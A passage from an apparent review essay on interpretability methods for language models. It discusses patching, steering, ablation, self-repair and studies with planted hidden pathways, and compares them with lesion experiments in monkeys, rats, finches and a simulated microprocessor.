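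The second criticism seems right. The first is weaker, since several components contribute to the answer in this task, and changing one alone need not change the answer. A low success rate also doesn't explain why exchanging part of the MLP's activation has a much larger effect than exchanging all of it.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the check in the table's second row can reject a good direction. For example, a network could copy its input $x$ to the first and third of three hidden numbers, giving $(x, 0, x)$, and output twice the second plus the third. The output then depends on $x$ only through the third number. But removing the part of that number's direction that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and exchanging along this vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

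This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. When rescaled to length one, as an exchange along a direction requires, the vector gives 5. But the misleading direction in this network would then pass the check too, because only one direction affects the output. The network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works, though the check did separate the two directions in GPT-2.

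The remaining disagreement is over how to describe the component. Another description is that $(u+d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-d)/\sqrt{2}$ both carry the subject's number and their opposite effects on the verb cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that nothing in their small network favours either description. For GPT-2 they find cancellation implausible, because it would have to happen in layer after layer, even in layers with random weights. The functional criterion gives another reason to discount the direction. In ordinary runs, the later layers receive the same thing from the component whether the subject is singular or plural, so they cannot be getting the subject's number from it. Wu and colleagues reasonably call such findings evidence of "latent causal structure", but latent structure shows what a network would do in a state it does not enter.

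### How edits leave the natural distribution

Exchanging single coordinates can produce an unnatural state. Suppose the activations for plural subjects fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that enough exchanges of this kind will produce a point outside the original region unless that region is a box whose sides are parallel to the exchanged axes.

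They also tested one example each of three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and exchanging trained directions. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural activations than two samples of natural activations differed from each other. This shows that standard methods can push activations outside the natural distribution, but three examples are too few to show how often this happens.

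Putting the model in a state it would not normally reach is not always harmful. A change along directions that no later layer uses has no effect on the output. Later layers might also use only the sign of a feature, so that a value of 3 has the same effect as a value of 1, even if 3 never normally occurs with the other values present. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim being tested. It does not undermine the claim that a direction can control the verb, but it may undermine the claim that the model normally uses that direction to choose the verb.

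Their example of a harmful case is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three hidden units and answers A if their total is positive. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or the second unit, never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to two B inputs makes the network answer A both times. For one input, the first unit causes the answer, as it does for some ordinary A inputs. For the other, the whole effect comes from the third unit, which is therefore a hidden pathway. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would report a success rate of 100%.

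An edit may also have side effects that appear only in other contexts, and no set of test prompts can cover every context. In an extension of the same network, the edited input still gets the answer A in most contexts, but in some it gets a third answer, C, which an ordinary input would not get there.

To keep edits closer to natural states, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search for a direction. The penalty pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended feature values. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without lowering the success rate. But an edit that stays close to natural activations can still activate a hidden pathway, and they had no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

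### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

Nobody knows which hidden pathways an ordinary language model has, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They used agreement sentences, such as "The keys near the cabinet", and sentences like "The king from Paris said that", which the model should continue with "he" rather than "she".

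Each planted unit computes

$$\max(0,\; w \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP, $w$ is a chosen direction, and the threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value that $w \cdot x$ reaches on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers do not change. If an edit pushes $x$ past the threshold, the unit can push the answer towards one of the two words. To find out whether a successful edit depends on the planted units, the experimenters switch them off. If the answer changes back, the edit succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

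Some of the pathways consist of new units, and others send extra input to either one or 64 existing neurons. In all of these, some neuron leaves its usual range. The in-range pathways are harder to detect because they spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each within its usual range, so only the combination is unusual. The study covered 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

On the sentences about gender, two measures of how far an edited activation is from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting edits that worked through a planted hidden pathway, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 (chance is 0.5). These edits were usually closer to natural activations than edits that worked normally. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the normal route often requires a larger one.

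Their own test examines the later layers instead. After an edit, they run the model again while holding each neuron in the later MLPs within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If $L$ is the logit difference after the edit and $L'$ the logit difference with these limits, the score is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(L)\,(L - L')\big)}{\text{median } |L| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}$$

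In the component with $u$ and $d$, the ordinary range of $d$ is only 0. Holding $d$ at 0 after the exchange along $v$ returns the logit difference from $+2$ to $-2$. The score is therefore $4/2 = 2$, which means that unusual activity contributed twice the network's normal margin.

The test has a second version, which first moves each layer's activation towards similar natural ones. The table shows how well each method picked out the wrong-mechanism cases among successful edits, as a range over models and tasks:

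| Method | AUROC, visible pathways | AUROC, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations (two measures) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting each later neuron to its usual range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving activations towards natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for visible pathways result partly from the test's design. When the planted units are new, their usual range is zero, so the test switches them off, which is almost how the experimenters define a wrong-mechanism success. The scores are also averages over configurations, and pooling all the configurations for GPT-2 and gender lowers the range from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. For in-range pathways, neither version is reliable. On gender in Qwen2.5-7B, no method did clearly better than chance.

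The experiment gives strong evidence that searching for a direction makes the problem worse. When the models contained visible pathways, 81–100% of the successful gender exchanges found by distributed alignment search depended mainly on the planted units. For number agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute the low figure for GPT-2 to its strong natural signal for number, which makes the search less likely to rely on the planted units.

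For gender in GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in the later layers cut the share of successes that used the planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search could not use the directions that normally carry the feature, almost all of its remaining successes still used the planted units, even with the penalty. A success in a search restricted this way is therefore not enough to show that the model has a second natural route.

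The results are more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful ordinary exchanges and additions in any model and task relied on neurons outside their usual range for more than a normal margin. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes from restricted searches, which were barred from only one main component and the best known direction, showed such reliance. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of the 154 successes from similar searches on agreement relied on unusual activity. All of the suspicious cases involved edits at the last token, which drove neurons that are active on ordinary text outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because nobody planted anything in these models and later layers may compensate for the limits in unpredictable ways.

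This reassurance is limited. In a control with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway through attention. All of these edits were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected less trouble, so the low rates don't count against their prediction about MLP layers.

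### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

The exchanges discussed so far act along straight directions, but a model may store some features in a more complicated form. To look for these, a researcher could pass the activation through a flexible, invertible function, exchange part of the result, and convert it back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that if there is no limit on the function, then for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, some function makes the exchanges match that algorithm. A match found this way is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

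The theorem makes five assumptions. First, the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can. Second, no layer loses information about the input. Third, at every layer, each possible output follows from at least one activation. Fourth, the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for all the steps of the algorithm. Fifth, the network solves the task.

This happens roughly because every text has its own activation, so the function can label each activation with whatever intermediate value the algorithm would compute for that text. After an exchange, the new combination of values usually belongs to no text. The function can then convert it into any activation from which the network gives the predicted answer, which means that the function, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

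The experiments suggest that the last assumption matters little in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained such functions on Pythia models that had random weights and could not do the task with two names. The exchanges still gave the predicted name 100% of the time. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but exchanges using a sufficiently flexible function were nearly perfect at every stage of training. Exchanges using linear maps were nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

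The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the function from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. But the experimenters scored these exchanges on examples held out of training, so memorising the test cases cannot explain the results.

An exchange is therefore evidence about a model only if we also assume something about how the model stores features. Assuming linearity makes success harder to achieve, though the direction $v$ shows that a linear exchange can still mislead. A researcher using a more flexible function could borrow the control task from probing and train the same function on an untrained copy of the model. If the exchanges work equally well there, their success is not evidence of anything the trained model has learned.

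### Steering and the response to a direction

Steering requires even less of the model than an exchange does. In the component with $u$ and $d$, exchanging $d$ between two sentences does nothing, because it is 0 in both. But adding 1 to $d$ raises the logit difference by 4 and changes "is" to "are". An exchange has an effect only if two real inputs differ along the chosen direction, whereas in steering the experimenter supplies the difference. Successful steering shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but not that the direction ever varies on ordinary text or varies with the right feature. No probe could read the subject's number from $d$, even though steering along $d$ changes the verb.

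The directions in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) are function vectors. To get one, Nadaf took the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to a new prompt's activations can make the model perform the task with no examples. Nadaf compared the vector's effect with the results of the logit lens, which applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix to an earlier activation to see which tokens score highest at that point.

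Nadaf tested steering and the logit lens on 12 tasks in six models, or 72 combinations, and counted a method as working if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Both methods worked in 58 combinations, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. For capitals, the gap was largest in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the steering vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but on unsteered prompts the right answer was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Nadaf writes that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task on every model, which is hard to reconcile with the three combinations where only the lens worked.

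A small neural network trained as a probe could read the answer in five of the ten combinations where only steering had worked. Comparison with probes trained on random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, prevented some false positives. When the task was to name an object's colour, the probe had the right answer among its top ten at least 82% of the time, but the random-label control did as well or better because there are few colours to choose from.

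These results don't show that function vectors work through hidden pathways, though they resemble the case of $d$. The vector comes from a difference between natural prompts, so activations do vary along its direction on ordinary text. Also, the lens and the probe test for the answer, such as "Paris", while the vector may carry an instruction to name the capital, which later layers then follow. Nadaf favours this interpretation, partly because applying the output matrix to the vectors doesn't yield the right answers. A more direct test of use would be to remove the vector's direction from the model's activations on prompts that contain worked examples and check whether the model can still do the task.

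The strength of a steering effect is also hard to interpret. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested directions for concepts such as Paris in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer under a common procedure that multiplies each direction by the same number in every model. But the size of the resulting push varied by model, from 12% to 27% of the activation's length. When they fixed the push as a share of that length, and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, the trend was no longer statistically significant. The estimate was still a rise of 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate trend remains possible.

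Steering itself passed Wu, Zhao and Chen's controls at every size. A direction for Paris had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. These results rule out a general disturbance as the explanation, but not a hidden pathway that responds specifically to the Paris direction. Wu, Zhao and Chen also found that holding the neuron most selective for a concept at a high value damaged the text without producing the concept, so selectivity for an input was a poor guide to what would steer the output.

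The same separation appears in SAE units. Nadaf cites Arad and colleagues' finding that the units a feature can be read from and the units that steer it "rarely co-occur". Bal's unit, which could be used for steering although it never became active, is an extreme example. A researcher who picks units by their steering effect may therefore collect many that the model does not use for that feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov's rule, that a unit must take clearly different values on unedited singular and plural sentences, would exclude most of these.

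The size of the push should come from the same unedited sentences. If the push is much larger than the usual difference between singular and plural subjects, it may change the verb only by putting the model in a state that no subject produces.

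## How ablation and patching differ from lesions in brains

Lesion experiments raise the same worry as an oversized push along a direction, because a brain that has just lost part of its input is also in a state it would not normally reach. Ablation and patching are better tests of use than lesions in most respects, but they are worse in one respect because a model has no time to settle after an edit. The last column of the table shows how each difference affects what a researcher can conclude about a model.

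| | Lesion or inactivation in a brain | Ablation or patching in a model | Inference to use in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A piece of tissue and everything its cells signal | A direction, unit, component or whole activation | Stronger, if the direction is the right one |
| Precision | Depends on how far a toxin, drug or light spreads | Exact | Stronger |
| Reversibility | Lesions are permanent, drugs and light temporary | Complete | Stronger |
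| Same input with and without the change | Only similar trials | Identical runs | Stronger |
| Replacement for the missing signal | Silence | Any value, including one from another input | Stronger with natural values, weaker with others |
| Time to adjust or relearn | Hours to months | None | Weaker from an effect; a null result is better evidence of disuse |
| Effects at a distance | Common, and experimenters seldom record them | Common, but measurable | Stronger if the researcher measures them |
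| Observability | A sample of cells | Every weight and activation | Stronger |

### What the experimenter changes

When Newsome and colleagues destroyed part of area MT with a toxin, they removed everything its cells signalled. Some MT neurons carry information about depth as well as motion, and the toxin could not remove one and spare the other. Editing a language model's activation along one direction can, at least in principle, remove the subject's grammatical number without changing the word's meaning, which comes much closer to changing only the feature being tested.

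The advantage depends on having the right direction. A direction comes from a probe, a search or a sparse autoencoder, and any of these can produce one that the model doesn't use, whereas MT exists whatever an experimenter believes about it. If removing a direction has no effect, the researcher may have removed the wrong one. An experimenter who destroys all of MT can at least be sure that its motion signals are gone.

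Drugs also spread beyond the injection site. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced small brain areas with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. They estimated how far it reached by injecting the same volume of a fluorescent dye. In birds, they also injected the same dose of muscimol 300 to 500 micrometres above the target, to check that the drug was not acting on a neighbouring area. An edit to a model doesn't need this control because it initially changes only the numbers the researcher specifies.

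A brain never receives exactly the same input twice while in the same condition. Before the MT lesion, Newsome and colleagues measured the monkey's threshold at least ten times for each speed of motion. The day after the lesion, they had only one measurement at each of three speeds. The monkey might have been less attentive or less thirsty that day, so it mattered that its thresholds in the other half of the visual field had not changed.

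Experimenters who use a temporary drug can test the same animal with and without it. Otchy and colleagues alternated muscimol and salt solution on successive experimental days, and tested the rats for only ten minutes at a time so that they could not learn to work around the drug. A researcher with a language model can run the same prompt with and without the edit and attribute every difference to the edit. This also makes very small effects detectable, so statistical significance is a poor guide to how much the model relies on a feature.

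Patching has no close equivalent in brains. To copy a state from one trial into another, an experimenter would have to record all the relevant cells during the first trial and impose the same activity on them during the second. A patch should produce one particular mistake, whereas a monkey with a damaged MT makes more mistakes, as it would after losing anything else the task requires.

An experimenter using lesions or drugs also can't choose what replaces a region's activity. Both methods stop the signal, much as zero ablation does, and so remove any steady drive the region supplied. Mean ablation would keep that drive, but no drug replaces a region's activity with its average.

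### Birdsong without Nif

Otchy and colleagues showed how misleading the loss of a steady input can be. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had found that this skill survives the destruction of motor cortex. Yet when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, far fewer of the rats' attempts came within 20% of the right interval, and their paws no longer followed the usual paths. The experimenters later destroyed the motor cortex of the rat that had received the weakest dose, and ten days after the operation it performed as well as before.

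The same thing happened in zebra finches. Nif is a small area that sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with muscimol in Nif on both sides sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babbling of young birds. Their syllable lengths resembled those of birds that had lost HVC. Five other birds permanently lost Nif on both sides. When they began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

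Recovery from brain damage often depends on practice, but these birds had not sung between the operation and the test. Each bird also recovered its own song, which would be hard to explain if the birds had learned a new way of singing.

To find out what had happened in the meantime, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC in 11 birds while they destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current. They analysed the four birds in which the current had destroyed more than 80% of Nif. HVC's spontaneous activity dropped at once and then recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was back to normal by the third. Across all the birds, larger lesions changed HVC's activity more, so the loss of Nif probably caused the change,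 rather than the current itself.

A simulation suggests how HVC could recover without relearning. It models HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next, with extra excitation from Nif. When this excitation stops, many neurons no longer reach their firing threshold, and activity moves along the chain more slowly or stops early. If the neurons gradually lower their thresholds until they fire at their usual rates, the chain works again. After the lesion, the birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early, and both problems disappeared within days. Otchy and colleagues say their results fit this explanation but do not exclude others.

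They call a circuit permissive if a behaviour requires its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for an adult's song, although it has other roles, such as helping young birds learn to imitate. Silencing Nif disrupts the adult's song, which would normally count as evidence of use, but Nif does not seem to meet the functional criterion, which requires an instructive role.

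In The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who was not involved, says that one could have suspected such effects at a distance, but nobody had shown them so explicitly, perhaps partly because experimenters seldom look for them. Watkins de Jong (2023) notes that studies that control neurons with light typically don't also record neuronal activity, and that when they do, they often record only at the illuminated site.

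Interpretability researchers can record every later component after an ablation, but they can't wait for the model to recover. The finches' recovery by the second day showed that the first day's result was misleading. Language models have no process like the one in HVC that readjusts thresholds, and their normalisation steps rescale each activation without learning a new baseline. Every ablation result is therefore like one from the first hours after a lesion, and a component that supplies only a constant can look essential however often the researcher repeats the experiment.

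Optimal ablation partly solves this problem. It replaces a component's output with a constant, which has roughly the same effect as the lower thresholds in the simulation because it restores a workable baseline without restoring information about the input. If the model still works with the best constant, the component was permissive on those prompts.

### When nothing happens

An animal's recovery from a permanent lesion can hide the fact that it had used the lost tissue. If an experimenter had tested the monkey with the MT lesion only after its week of daily practice, they would have found no deficit and might have concluded that the lost tissue played no part in seeing motion. Newsome and colleagues attribute the full recovery partly to the small size of the lesion. In another monkey, they destroyed MT completely on one side. Its thresholds fell after the first week but stayed permanently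 higher than before the lesion, so pathways outside MT must have taken over some of its function.

Such recovery can take much longer. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (Torok, Luebbert and colleagues, 2023), experimenters silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing, and kept them silent. The birds' songs were severely disturbed for about two months before they recovered, although the circuit's activity returned only partly to normal.

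Experimenters who test an animal soon after a lesion can therefore mistake a permissive area for one that supplies information. If they wait, they can miss an area that the animal used before it recovered. A null result is most informative immediately after the lesion, before the animal could have relearned anything.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. LIP seemed to be where the decision was made, because its activity resembled a gradual accumulation of evidence and its random fluctuations correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices. The correlation was weak in MT. Yet silencing MT with muscimol severely impaired the monkeys' judgements, whereas silencing LIP the same way had no measurable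 effect.

The drug was clearly working in LIP, because it affected eye movements in another task where the monkeys could choose freely between targets. A null result from steering needs the same kind of positive control. The judgements also stayed normal across trials and sessions, which is evidence against gradual compensation. Someone with only the recordings would have wrongly picked LIP as the area the judgements depended on.

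Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating LIP changed how quickly animals reported a direction of motion. They take this to support the claim that LIP represents the strength of the evidence. The stimulation result is compatible with the inactivation result. Stimulation shows that later stages can respond to LIP, just as steering shows that later stages of a model can respond to a direction. The monkeys could still judge motion without the inactivated cells, so either other cells supplied the same information or the judgement did not normally depend on LIP.

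Eye movements provide a simpler example of redundancy. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques in animals, describes two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger a rapid eye movement when stimulated. Both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Permanently losing one area impairs eye movements only temporarily, but losing both impairs them persistently. Removing each area separately and testing after recovery would therefore make it seem that neither matters.

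In the mouse experiment by Li and colleagues (2016), after the experimenters briefly silenced one side of the motor area, the other side restored the plan for a movement within the same trial. Hu and colleagues point out that recordings alone could not have shown whether each side maintains its activity by itself, the two sides hold redundant copies, or they depend on each other. The experiment supported a mixture of the last two.

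A mouse's brain can restore the disturbed state because the two sides of the brain send signals to each other. In a single pass through a language model, signals only travel forward. If a researcher overwrites the activation at "keys" in layer 5, later components can compensate for the effects of the change but can't restore the original activation.

### Compensation within a single run

Researchers noticed such compensation in models when they removed a component and the output changed less than they expected. In the sentences about Mary and John, for example, some heads in GPT-2 small contribute more to the right name when the main heads for the task are missing. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues named the phenomenon after the monster that grows new heads. When they removed a layer of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, other layers compensated. They also found late MLPs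 that normally lower the score of the leading token.

Rushing and Nanda followed this up in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They attributed part of the effect to the final normalisation, which rescales whatever remains in the activation, and part to a small number of neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

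Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the removed signal, and stop when there is nothing left to oppose. In their view, nothing switches on after the ablation.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of "are" after a plural subject, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 1, which leaves a difference of $+2$. If the researcher replaces the head's output with its average, both the head and the neuron contribute 0. The difference falls by 2, although the head had been adding 3. The neuron follows the same rule before and after the replacement, though it can look as if it has repaired a third of the damage.

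A true backup would instead start contributing when the head is missing, and could hide the loss completely.

The two cases differ in how well a lack of effect under ablation supports the conclusion that a head is unused. In the first case, the drop of 2 is exactly the head's net contribution to ordinary runs, once the opposing neuron's effect is included. Ablation therefore underestimates the head's direct contribution but measures its net contribution correctly. With a backup, ablation gets both wrong. If most self-repair comes from opposition already present in ordinary runs, null results in models are more trustworthy than they have seemed, at least as evidence about a component's net effect on the output.

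To tell the cases apart, Ahmad and colleagues vary how much of the signal they remove. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one property. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a feature's values on the two prompts, $\Delta$ the value on the partner prompt minus the value on the prompt itself, and $v$ the value that the researcher puts in. The dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the feature has its usual value, at $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about which prompt it came from, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's value.

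On this scale, zero ablation can reverse or strengthen a signal instead of removing it. In the earlier agreement example, the feature was 4 for plural subjects and 2 for singular ones, so $m = 3$. For a plural subject, $\Delta = -2$, and setting the feature to 0 gives a dose of $-3$, well past the singular value. For a singular subject, $\Delta = 2$, and the same edit gives a dose of $+3$, which makes the singular signal three times as strong as usual. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 in both cases, but in a real model the mean will not be the exact midpoint of every pair, so the dose will vary from prompt to prompt.

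Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to label factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the signal for the answer. The experimenters set these neurons to different doses and measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right answer. They found that its contribution was close to a straight line:

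$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ opposes the signal, and they call it a counterweight. A backup component's contribution would instead stay flat until enough of the signal was missing, then rise.

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The model's weights roughly indicated which components would respond most. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases checked.

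This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair is a smooth response already present in ordinary runs. It is less clear how much of self-repair this response explains. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and tested one kind of question at a single token. In GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten heads they could test on the sentences about Mary and John followed the rule, all as counterweights, and the response levels off at doses below $-1$. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that although the test with intermediate doses shows that the response is smooth, other smooth curves might fit as well as a line.

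In one sense, compensation in a model could not have been a reaction. The model's weights are fixed, so every component computes the same function of its input before and after the ablation. The open question was whether that function has a threshold.

Self-repair in a model weakens a null result less than plasticity in a brain does. After a lesion, an animal may learn a new way to do the task, and the experimenter can't easily reconstruct the old one. A model can't learn a new method during the run, so whatever compensates for the ablated component was already in the weights. Researchers can also measure this compensation. They first hold every later component at its pre-ablation value to find the direct effect, then release the components one by one to find which ones compensate.

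### Every transistor in a chip

Full access to a system and exact lesions may still not be enough to understand it. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip in early Atari and Apple computers. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so the results of any method can be checked against its known design. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and removed each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time.

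Removing any one of 1,560 transistors from the chip stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only some of the games. Even a transistor needed for only one game carries out a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that has nothing to do with that game in particular. A neuroscientist who found a brain area necessary for only one behaviour might well conclude that it was specialised for that behaviour, and the same reasoning would imply that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

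The lesions correctly showed that Donkey Kong depended on those transistors under the conditions tested, but they didn't show what the transistors computed. Lesioning 1,565 other transistors had no effect, but that doesn't mean much of the chip is useless, because three games may not use everything it can do.

Jonas and Kording tried other standard methods, including analyses of recorded activity, and found interesting structure but no good account of how the chip processes information. They did not copy values from one run into another, as patching does. Someone who suspected that a wire holds the carry in an addition could copy its value from one sum into another and predict the new answer. This would be a much better test than cutting the wire, but the researcher would have to think of the carry first.

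### Language models with artificial aphasia

Some researchers have recently tried to make lesions in models more like lesions in people. Aphasia is a loss of language abilities after brain damage, and clinicians have long used its symptoms to infer what the damaged areas do. Such inferences have known limits. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice showed that damaging a small neural network can impair one ability in some cases and a different ability in others, even if the network has no separate module for either.

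In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion parameters each. They set between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero, then asked the damaged models to describe scenes, repeat sentences and answer questions. Another language model scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, along with 6,000 samples of human speech, most from people with aphasia.

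Roll and colleagues found all the symptoms they looked for in the models, but in very different proportions from the human samples. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' outputs, while the models got stuck in repetition far more often (43.4% against 10.9%). Part of the difference in repetition may come from the method, because the models always chose the most probable next token, which can make repetition worse. The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set that speech therapists had scored, 50 of 306 human samples matched the template for a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 from models.

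Damage to attention and damage to the MLPs produced reliably different mixtures of symptoms. This suggests some division of labour, but zeroing a weight matrix affects every feature that passes through it, so the experiment can't show that a model uses any particular one. Roll and colleagues concede that their lesions can put a model into states unlike any in its training, so they describe the results as a "controlled stress test" and not as evidence of what a component normally does by itself. Replacing the weights with their averages gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the differences come only from using zeros.

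In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging any single layer had no detectable effect, but damaging several layers together did. The single-layer result doesn't show that the individual layers do nothing, and the same reasoning applies to the two brain areas that control eye movements.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) propose human brain damage as a standard for judging lesions in models in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained a statistical model to predict where a stroke patient's brain was damaged from the patient's errors in naming pictures or completing sentences. They then added random noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter language model, gave it the same tests, and used its errors to predict a "lesion". They compared this prediction with the lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The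 prediction matched these lesions better than those of five random patients in 67% of conditions for picture naming and 68% for sentence completion.

This result could occur even if the language model were organised nothing like a brain, because the predictor had learned from patients how errors relate to lesions. Any set of errors within the human range, whatever its source, should therefore lead it to predict lesions like those of patients with similar errors. The match does show that errors carry information about lesions in people. The model's errors of meaning and errors of sound also led to predictions of damage in different brain pathways, but Fridriksson and colleagues accept that this difference may come from the patients' data.

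The researchers also accept that similar symptoms can have different causes. A patient who fails to name a picture may still be trying to find the word, while a heavily damaged model may fail because its probabilities have collapsed. The study excluded conditions in which the model almost never answered, but partial collapses could remain. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in companies that hold patents on the method.

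*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extreme case of an unnatural state. The study used six language models to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. When the experimenters zeroed the 1% of weights that ranked highest among those important to all three languages, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%. They conclude that people and models share a core of language processing common to the three languages.

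In one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, the lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model predicted text far worse than chance. Its activations also stopped predicting how a brain responds to a story, which is unsurprising after so much damage.

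Cui and colleagues got more informative results by zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language. The models still worked, but their predictions became worse, mainly for native speakers of that language.
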